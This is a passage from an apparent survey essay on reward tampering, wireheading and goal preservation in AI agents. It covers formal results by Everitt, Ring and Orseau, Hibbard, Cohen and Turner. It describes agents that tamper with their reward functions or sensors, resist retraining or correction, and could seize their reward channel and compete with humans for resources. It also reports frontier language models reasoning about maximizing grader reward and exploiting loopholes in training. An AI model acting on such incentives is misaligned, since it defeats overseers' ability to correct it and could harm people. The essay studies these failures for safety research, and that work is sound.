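A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong knowledge has no tolerance of this kind. It solves a slightly wrong problem exactly, and any successor it installs must also be optimal for that problem. The error therefore stays the same size at every step, though it need not be small. Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that discounts the future too heavily. Its loss doesn't grow with time either, but their formula implies that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, where 0.99 would be correct, can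 lose about 87 out of a possible 100. Such an agent might take full utility for the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, rather than nothing for seven steps and full utility from then on.

Discounting also determines how fast imperfect choices can compound. With the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 9 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and only at step 918 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Somebody who really discounts the future at the agent's rate need not worry, since the whole loss is worth at most 0.01 at the start. The problem arises when designers care about the distant future and add a discount factor only to make planning manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely.

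The bound applies to the expected loss, so the loss in an unlucky history can exceed it. In an example adapted from the paper's, an agent installs a successor that behaves perfectly unless its first observation is one with probability 0.001, after which it never does anything useful. The expected loss at step 1 is only 0.009, but if the rare observation occurs, the agent has lost everything by step 2.

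In this model the agent rewrites only its policy, so clip production could collapse while the written utility function stays unchanged. This happened when the stored routine kept feeding wire to a worn-out machine.

These are worst cases, and they are so bad partly because of the model's assumptions. The agent can make any rewrite at any time, no human can step in to correct it, and its errors may fall wherever they do the most damage. Tětek and colleagues write that their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this poorly. They suspect that more realistic models would show a similar pattern of growth over long periods, but they haven't shown this, and they leave the analysis of randomly distributed errors to future work. An agent that made mistakes at random might rarely encounter a chain of successors as harmful as the one in their example.

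In this model, an agent that knew the size of its own errors wouldn't necessarily be more reluctant to modify itself, because it would have to reason about those errors with the same procedure that produces them.

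## Tampering with the reward function

An agent can change its goal without editing its own program. In many machines the reward function is a separate program on a nearby computer, and a user may keep adjusting it. An action that affects the computer or the user can therefore change what the agent later counts as success. Everitt and colleagues asked in their 2021 paper which designs give an agent a reason to take such actions.

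### Tampering and exploitation

One definition of reward-function tampering is based on the user's assumptions. A user who installs a reward function expects it to match the intended goal, either immediately or after some corrections, as long as certain conditions hold. For example, the user might assume that nobody changes the code and that the agent doesn't mislead the person giving feedback. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. Whether an action is tampering therefore depends on the user's assumptions and can't be determined from a task description that lists only states, actions and rewards.

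Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. Similarly, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write itself an update that always returns the maximum reward.

An agent can also earn unintended reward while leaving the function alone. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe an agent that is meant to stack blocks and is rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face. It may learn to flip the block over instead. The function still works as written, so the remedy is to write a better one, but that does not help against an agent that can replace the function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that the remedy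 for tampering is to build machines that cannot gain control of their reward signals. Everitt and colleagues doubt that locks and encryption will stop a sufficiently capable agent, so they look for agents that have no reason to tamper even when they could.

### Two rocks and a diamond

Their running example is the grid whose initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds. Two settings, each either −1 or +1, determine the reward at step $t$:

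$$R_t=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the machine starts with these reversed. The user, who can correct both, stands on the agent's direct route to the rocks and diamonds. Each of two other tiles flips one setting. The user assumes the agent will not walk around the user or step on these two tiles.

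Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, all three fit into the goal area, and each agent has enough time that the steps it spends walking hardly matter. The table gives each agent's reward per step after it has finished pushing.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Score by the initial settings | Score by the intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both to +1 and brings in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
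| Scores the future by its current settings and foresees changes | Walks around the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Scores the future by its current settings and ignores changes | Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Learns the intended settings | Goes to the user first and brings in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first agent is the standard reinforcement learning agent, and it scores the future much like the hedonistic agent in the 2016 model. With the initial settings, it can get a reward of at most 2 per step. It can raise this maximum to 3 by flipping the diamond setting, so it does that and collects everything. This plan is not the best one under either the initial reward function or the intended one.

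*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a general version of this result. If one action rewires the reward channel so that every later reward is fixed at a high enough value, that action beats every plan without tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent must also stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, so the prospect of tampering gives it a reason to preserve itself and to deceive. This step requires the agent to count being switched off as a loss, which *Core Safety Values* explicitly assumes by setting all reward after shutdown to zero.

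### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else, with arrows for possible influence. For the standard agent, two kinds of path lead from its first action $A_1$ to its next reward $R_2$:

$$A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow R_2$$

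$S_2$ is the position of the objects at step 2, and $\Theta_2$ is the pair of settings at that step. The left-hand path represents the job the user wants done, and the right-hand path represents tampering.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such paths to test whether an agent can have what they call an instrumental control incentive on some quantity $X$. The agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, the expected utility would change if its decision affected $X$ as a different decision would have, with the decision's other effects unchanged. They prove that, in diagrams with a single decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The choice of a whole policy can count as the single decision.

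The theorem can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. If no path exists, influencing $X$ cannot bring the agent any utility, whatever the numbers are. If a path exists, the theorem shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive. An arrow permits an influence that may be zero. The flip tiles might be broken, for instance, or the reward function might already give the maximum in every state, in which case Everitt and colleagues note that the standard agent gains nothing by tampering. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. An agent with no incentive to change $X$ may still change it as a side effect of something else.

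*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. One path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the program may gain by stirring up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The designers can remove that path by basing the reward on the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original tastes, so that shifting the user's opinions earns no reward.

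### Scoring the future by the current function

Current-reward optimisation removes the tampering path in a similar way. At step $k$, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\Theta_k$ is the pair of settings in force at step $k$. Those settings were in place before the agent acted, so no action can alter them. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the tampering problem, when he designed the Gödel machine, and they credit him with this solution.

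The agent must be able to find out what reward the function would give for an imagined state, but standard reinforcement learning supplies only a reward number after each step. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter believe that designers could convert most model-based agents fairly easily and that agents without a world model may be harder to convert. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the method is easiest when the agent knows the settings of its reward function.

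If the settings change, the agent will choose its later actions by the new ones, but the formula doesn't specify whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues call a design that does "TI-considering" and one that doesn't "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. The names "change-aware" and "change-blind" are easier to remember.

The change-aware agent plans like the realistic agent of 2016, so it avoids the user and both flip tiles. It works backwards from the last step, calculating for each state and each possible pair of settings what it would then do. In the diagram, its reason is the path

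$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow S_3\rightarrow R_3$$

which runs through its own next action. The three conditions on the reward function (private, uninformative and state-based) rule out any other kind of path through the settings.

The change-blind agent does a simpler calculation that never predicts the settings. It plans to bring in rocks, takes the direct route, and meets the user, who corrects it. Then it makes a new plan and fetches the diamond. If the correction came later, the agent might have to push rocks out of the goal area to make room. Everitt and colleagues need only two of the three conditions for this agent, because an agent that does not expect to see its future reward function cannot expect to learn anything from it.

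The change-blind agent brings in the diamond only because of where the user happens to stand. It has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks indefinitely.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that existing learning algorithms may already differ in this way, with Q-learning naturally change-blind and some variants of Sarsa change-aware. Q-learning estimates the value of acting as well as possible from the next step on, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm learns about its own policy or another one doesn't predict whether the agent adapts to modification. One generalisation of Sarsa ends up behaving exactly like Q-learning.

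### Protection from accidents or openness to correction

A change-blind agent accepts bad changes to its reward function as readily as good ones. If a flip tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would walk across the tile, whereas a change-aware agent would go around. In an earlier version of the grid, the agent could change the rules by pushing words. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter note that their agent, which began by collecting diamonds, could switch to collecting rocks if it accidentally pushed a word. The choice between the two designs therefore depends largely on how much the designer trusts the initial reward function.

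Opryshko and colleagues tested a protective design in a case where the initial reward function was correct. Their method, a practical form of current-reward optimisation, is added to an agent that learns by trial and error. Whenever an experience brings a reward that the agent's reward model didn't predict, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. If those estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the test rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$.

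In their version of the grid, each diamond earns 1 per step and each rock loses 1, until the agent presses a switch that raises the reward for rocks to 10. The designers still want diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the protected agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. A simpler agent that froze its reward model after initial training and skipped the test did equally well in this grid and in four of the six other tasks. Most of the benefit in those tasks seems to come from scoring by the old reward function. The test mattered more in a task where the frozen model contained errors and the simpler agent's true performance collapsed.

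The protected agent had learned its reward model in a copy of the grid without the switch, so it began with a reward model worth protecting. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. If the agent had started out favouring rocks, the same test would presumably have discarded the experiences that could correct it.

When the reward function represents a person's wishes, neither scoring outcomes by the current function nor scoring them by future ones is clearly right. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a program that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 the first time and at +100 each time after it has changed him. A program that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them converts him, because the later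 gains outweigh the initial loss. A program that always uses his initial ratings leaves him alone, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when it starts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either can lead to unwanted influence or is so cautious that it permits only inaction in many settings.

Other designs try to ensure that the agent loses no expected reward when it is corrected. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe an agent that receives a one-off compensatory reward when its reward function changes. This reward equals the difference between what the agent could expect under the old function and what it can expect under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one afterwards.

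Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats authorised corrections differently from all other changes. The designer names the channels through which corrections may come and gives the agent a free option to refuse them. The agent then has no need to go out of its way to avoid the user. The designer also replaces the old goal $G$ with a reward for each action $a$ in state $s$:

$$R_C=Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{accept}]$$

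$Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse})$ is the total reward the agent expects under its old goal if it takes action $a$ and refuses corrections. The agent receives this amount whether or not it accepts corrections, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it does. It maximises only the reward for its current choice.

Suppose that, by the rock-favouring function, the direct route is worth 20 if the agent can refuse the user's correction, and the detour is worth 18. With $\delta=1$, the agent gets 21 for taking the direct route and accepting, 20 for taking it and refusing, and at most 19 for the detour, so it walks past the user and accepts the correction. Changes made any other way still lower $Q_G$, so the agent continues to guard against them. The agent receives the reward before its action takes effect, so tampering would come too late to increase that reward.

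Hudson proves that, until someone requests a correction, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent did. The proof assumes that the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own goal and that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. These assumptions are close to the state-based and private conditions. In a grid with authorised and unauthorised shutdown tiles, the transformed agent usually disabled only the unauthorised ones, as Hudson intended. Agents with ordinary training, bonuses for updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never disabled only the unauthorised tiles.

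This seems the most promising way to get both protection and correction, but it only ensures that the agent accepts corrections when they come. The agent may do serious damage before anyone requests a correction, or block the correction channel as a side effect of something else. To extend the design to machines that the agent builds, Hudson needs a list of the actions that would create machines that don't accept corrections, and no full list exists.

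### Learning what the user intended

An agent can also treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The agent can't tamper with the intended function, because its actions don't affect what the user meant. If the agent scores plans by that function, and the user's data is private and carries no information about how the world will develop, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative.

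In the grid, this agent goes to the user first. Suppose it considers the rock-favouring and the diamond-favouring settings equally likely. Without more information, two rocks have an expected value of $0.5\times2+0.5\times(-2)=0$ per step, and the diamond also has an expected value of 0. If the agent asks the user, it can bring in whichever objects the user wants, for an expected value of $0.5\times2+0.5\times1=1.5$ per step. The visit is worth making even if the user stands in a far corner, which is not true for the change-blind agent.

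The agent would lose this advantage if its programmer made the small, tempting mistake of having it score every imagined future by its current best guess about the intended function. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces a change-blind agent. Its guess stays at fifty-fifty in every future it imagines, so it scores every plan at 0 and has no reason to ask. To avoid this, the planner has to simulate what the agent would learn along each possible future.

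Direct learning depends on the designer's account of how the user's behaviour reflects the intended goal. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't check this account against experience. If the designer wrongly tells it that the user's answers are random, it will ignore a correct answer. Designers often assume that the user acts more or less rationally to get the task done, but this assumption fails for data that the agent has corrupted.

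The counterfactual method needs no such account. The designer specifies a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the safe policy would have led to the diamond-favouring function, so it collects the diamond. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write the reward itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it instead had to maximise what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on.

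Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment, outside the agent's control, determine which reward function is correct. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* finds that the two research groups' diagrams of this kind of learning look very similar.

Their experiments show what can go wrong without it. An agent in a small grid can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The agent is supposed to ask a parent which career to follow, and until it asks, it gives each career's reward function a weight of one half. It knows that both parents would say "doctor", which would limit its reward to less than 1. If it doesn't ask, it can get $0.5\times10-0.1=4.9$ by collecting the money, so it never asks. Under the doctor's reward function, it earns −0.1. A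 counterfactual agent, which follows whatever the mother would have said, goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

An agent can benefit from tampering with its reward function even if its actions leave the expected reward function unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip and normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two goals, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the program now has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

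According to Armstrong and colleagues, if people can modify a process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly have some way to steer it. To avoid this, designers must decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback when the designers have overlooked something, since they may notice the problem only because of what the agent actually did.

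Uninfluenceable learning can also make an agent too eager for information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. But an agent that is unsure of its future reward function may take more care to avoid side effects, because it plans for several possible functions.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with change-blindness. The agent anticipates what it will learn about the user's wishes, but plans as if nobody will change how it learns, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. If it starts interrogating people, the user can replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, which makes the agent an ordinary change-blind one.

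## Tampering with what the reward function observes

A reward function can score only the information it receives. For example, a self-driving car might earn reward when its GPS receiver shows that it is at the destination. If the car finds a bug that makes the receiver show this from anywhere, it has no further reason to drive. The car still plans with the same reward function, but its score no longer depends on whether it arrives.

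Everitt and colleagues (2021), who give this example, treat input tampering as separate from reward-function tampering. An agent tampers with its input when it changes how observations relate to task-relevant features of the world, beyond the range the designer intended. A sensor's readings can also change for harmless reasons, such as a robot turning its head. The definition refers to task-relevant features because tampering can leave the sensor working perfectly. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond up to a camera, the camera still shows what is in front of it but no longer shows where the diamonds are.

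One version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid has a tile that adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current reward function counts fake diamonds the same as real ones.

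When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has a reason not to tamper with the camera, because doing so would also disrupt its own view. Giving the reward function a separate camera as a precaution makes tampering more attractive, because the agent can then tamper without losing its view.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They gave agents modelled on AIXI a device called a delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and a small program in the box can replace it with another. At each step the agent chooses both a move in the world and a program for the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The agent is not told about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think the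 box probably exists.

Their reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 with each observation and tries to make the total as large as possible. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if rewards would be perfect in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

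$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r=0.5$, that happens once $P$ passes two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent earns one point when its observations pass a written test, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose the real work takes 20 steps, but a sequence of three observations would pass the test. The agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{3-20}$, or about 1 in 131,000. The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to output something perfectly predictable, such as an endless run of zeros.

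Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently. They offer arguments rather than full proofs, and this one applies only to an agent that already knows its environment, although they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

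The knowledge-seeker is protected because observations it produces itself can't give it the information it seeks. Its goal doesn't refer directly to the world, since it computes utility from its history, as the other three agents do. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But the protection depends on the goal of gathering information, so it doesn't carry over to agents with other goals, such as making paperclips.

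Ring and Orseau also consider what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box show zero reward. The reward-seeker can then count on perfect reward for as long as its original code survives, so the best version of it acts exactly like an agent that only aims to preserve that code. Its written objective would be very secure, but would no longer depend on anything in the world except the agent's own safety. Requiring the agent to prove that every rewrite is beneficial wouldn't help either. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has this requirement, would also use the box.

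### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the agent's complete record of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that removes the incentive to tamper by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy. In the fake-diamond grid, this function would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then standing still. But a designer who could write that function could write the policy directly and wouldn't need a planner.

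Hibbard proposed something more practical in 2012. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the states of things in the model. The utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

where $q$ is the learned model and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those that the agent never observes. The agent works out how probable each hidden history is and averages their utilities.

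The history includes the agent's own actions, and the remedy depends on this. Suppose a paperclip agent tapes a photograph of a million clips over its camera. Its model predicts that the camera will show a million clips whether or not any exist, so the image isn't evidence of clips and doesn't raise the expected count. The tampering only stops the agent from seeing the warehouse.

Hibbard illustrates the method with an example that can be pictured as a lamp behind a wall. Every four steps, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off until the next toss. At each step, the agent predicts whether the lamp will be on at the next step and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. A sensor shows the lamp's state, but the agent can make the sensor show anything.

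The agent first learns how its surroundings work during a training period. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the sensor returns to its previous value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the learned model contains a lamp as well as a sensor reading. The designer's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then refers to the lamp.

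If the agent watches the lamp, it can predict three of every four steps with certainty and has an even chance on the other, for an average of $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it overrides the sensor, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent that scored its bets against the sensor reading would override the sensor, since it could then make the reading match every bet.

| Utility compares the bet with | Leave the sensor alone | Override the sensor |
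|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The lamp is unpredictable enough that the agent needs its sensor. Hibbard acknowledges that if the lamp switched on and off in a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern would lose nothing by covering the sensor. It would keep betting correctly, but it wouldn't notice if the lamp broke. Hibbard also says that he demonstrates the method on examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

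The method also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than self-deception, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair answer for errors the agent meets by accident, but a planner's search for the highest predicted score can lead it straight to its model's errors, as with the paperclip agent whose new image recogniser led it to print photographs of clips.

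### When retraining reverses the score

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. A model-based agent usually keeps a compact summary of its history, called a belief state, and uses it to predict what comes next. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The designer defines the reward function on this belief state instead of on the raw observations.

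The difficulty is that two models can encode the same belief differently. In the paper's example, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a full warehouse, state 2 is an empty one, and the reward function returns the first number. An agent using the first model gets 0.9 when it is 90% sure the warehouse is full. If engineers retrain the model and the new version happens to use the second encoding, the same belief about the same warehouse gets the agent only 0.1, even though nobody has changed the reward function or the sensors. The agent can then get back to 0.9 by emptying the warehouse.

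An agent that foresees such a reversal has a reason to prevent it. According to Claim 8 in their paper, a change-aware agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It scores the future with its current model and reward function, so it gives a low score to a future in which its successor empties the warehouse. The agent may therefore resist retraining that would make its model more accurate. Suppose better predictions would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 if the encoding stayed the same, but a reversed encoding would leave it with 0. The agent would then accept retraining only if it thought the chance of a reversal was below 10%.

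The agent would have no such objection if somebody corrected the reward function at the same time, so that it read the second number instead of the first. Hibbard's original scheme includes a similar step. His utility function starts as a specification, such as a description or a picture, which the agent matches to structures in its learned model, and the match may change as the model does. A good matching program would find the full warehouse under either encoding, though Hibbard assumes that such programs exist and doesn't say how they work. His agent also learns automatically, by fitting its model to past observations, so it never decides whether to improve the model. Claim 8, by contrast, concerns agents whose actions can affect the retraining.

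Claim 9 describes a way to remove the resistance. A change-blind agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. If it also assumes that its later selves won't treat their new models as information about the world, it has nothing to gain by blocking or causing a change to the model. Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a private model.

The change-blind agent would let the engineers retrain it, but it would still clear out the warehouse afterwards if they left the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A model trained only to predict observations need not represent the true positions of the diamonds unless a later observation could depend on them. In the grid, the positions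 do matter, because a fifth fake picture clears the others away and reveals the real diamonds again.

### Whether an advanced agent would seize its reward

These results show what an agent might have reason to do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent working for reward would probably take control of the process that delivers it, and that people would not survive.

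In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter set aside the problem of choosing a good goal by imagining a magic box. The box displays an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. An agent that maximised the number on the box would by definition do good.

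Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. A person playing an unfamiliar video game, for example, guesses what might score points and tries it. The agent with the camera has two hypotheses that fit its whole past equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

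The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of information. The third is that it doesn't initially consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis. The fourth is that it loses little by testing the two hypotheses. The agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis.

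An agent might run this test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1, expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work, and could get 1 per step by controlling the camera if the hypothesis is right. The test takes one step, during which the agent earns no reward. With 1,000 steps left, the expected total reward is 600 for honest work and $999\times(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.6)$, or about 639, for testing first. With only ten steps left, it is 6 for honest work and 5.76 for testing first, so the agent doesn't run the test.

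The fifth assumption is that some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure the camera permanently. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. Here, the agent and people would compete for energy, some of which people need to grow food. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and Cohen thinks it would do so even to raise its probability of lasting perfect reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$.

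Cohen doesn't claim that the assumptions hold for every machine, and several of his safety proposals work by breaking one of them. A chess program would give little weight to the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer awards it points, because the rules of chess explain its rewards much more simply. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards wouldn't gain enough from the test to justify running it. Cohen also proposes sealing an agent in a room with its operator and ending the agent's run before the door opens, so that the agent can't gain power outside in time to affect its reward. He has designed an agent that doesn't explore rationally in the way the second assumption requires, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

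Covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count" would not rule out the camera hypothesis, because the agent could adopt a slightly longer version: "my reward is what reaches the camera, unless someone presses the button". Cohen thinks repeated exceptions of this kind might make the hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and would like researchers to test this.

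All of this assumes that the agent has to learn its goal from a signal. An agent with Hibbard's kind of utility function doesn't have to, because the function is already defined over a particular part of the agent's model. Such an agent could discover that its camera is easy to fool and still have no reason to fool it. The third assumption therefore fails for that agent, provided that its designer specified the right part of the model.

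### Turner's reply

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For someone who likes pizza, that would mean choosing the brain's reward signal over eating the pizza. He doesn't expect training to produce many such agents.

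Turner's argument is about how reward changes an agent during training. When an agent earns reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the computations behind its recent actions become more likely to guide it in similar situations. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This mostly strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and collect less rubbish. Because it cares about collecting rubbish, it leaves the button alone. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, applied to a goal the robot acquired in training.

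One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, just as training in mazes with only red doors can't distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. So the selection argument alone isn't enough to conclude that an agent will aim at reward.

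In 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and don't plan with a world model. He accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but doubts that we can infer much from its behaviour about the networks people train. He and Cohen therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Cohen describes an agent that plans far ahead, uses a world model to work out where reward comes from, and chooses actions by how much reward they will bring, whereas Turner describes a network that is shaped by reward but need not represent it. The paperclip agent with a reward function in its planner resembles Cohen's agent if the function reads a camera, but resembles neither if the function reads a well-specified part of the agent's model.

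The remaining dispute is whether the second kind of machine tends to turn into the first. Cohen argues in the interview that an agent facing a series of new video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that it could then gain by interfering with that observation. He finds it hard to believe that a machine could become much better than people at getting reward without in some sense trying to get it.

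A simple case supports his claim that this is possible. A network without memory, trained when only the left of two levers pays, learns to pull the left one. If the payout moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps pulling left. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn a more general strategy if it trains on many such switches. It then changes levers after a few failures, with no further adjustment to its parameters. The same kind of model-free training can produce both networks, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether the result pursues reward. But the network with memory learned its strategy because the lever that paid kept changing during training, and a robot that always earns reward for rubbish in bins might never need to learn such a strategy.

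Turner has since conceded part of the point. In 2022 he asked why an agent would have thoughts about reward early enough in training for reward to strengthen them. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood that language models would already have such thoughts available from their earlier training on text when reinforcement learning began. He says experiments are needed to determine whether training strengthens them.

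Experiments so far suggest that training sometimes leads models to seek reward in unintended ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without any special prompting. In one example published by OpenAI, a model deciding how to answer a board in a training exercise writes that it must choose the answer "to maximize final reward". *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including an opportunity for reward tampering. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

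A model's reasoning about the grader is still an unreliable measure of its goals, because the model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. And as Apollo Research points out, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore train the model further on invented documents to change what it believes the grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour follows. Even a clear result wouldn't establish that reward is the model's terminal goal. OpenAI notes that a model might seek the grader's approval to protect some other objective, unrelated to its reward, from modification.

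## When a better world model no longer contains what the goal refers to

An agent protects its goal by scoring predicted futures with its present utility function, which works only if the function can score them. Suppose the paperclip agent's function reads a field called "clips in warehouse", and the agent adopts a more accurate world model that has no such field. The planner then has no number to compare plans by, even though nobody has edited the function or touched a sensor.

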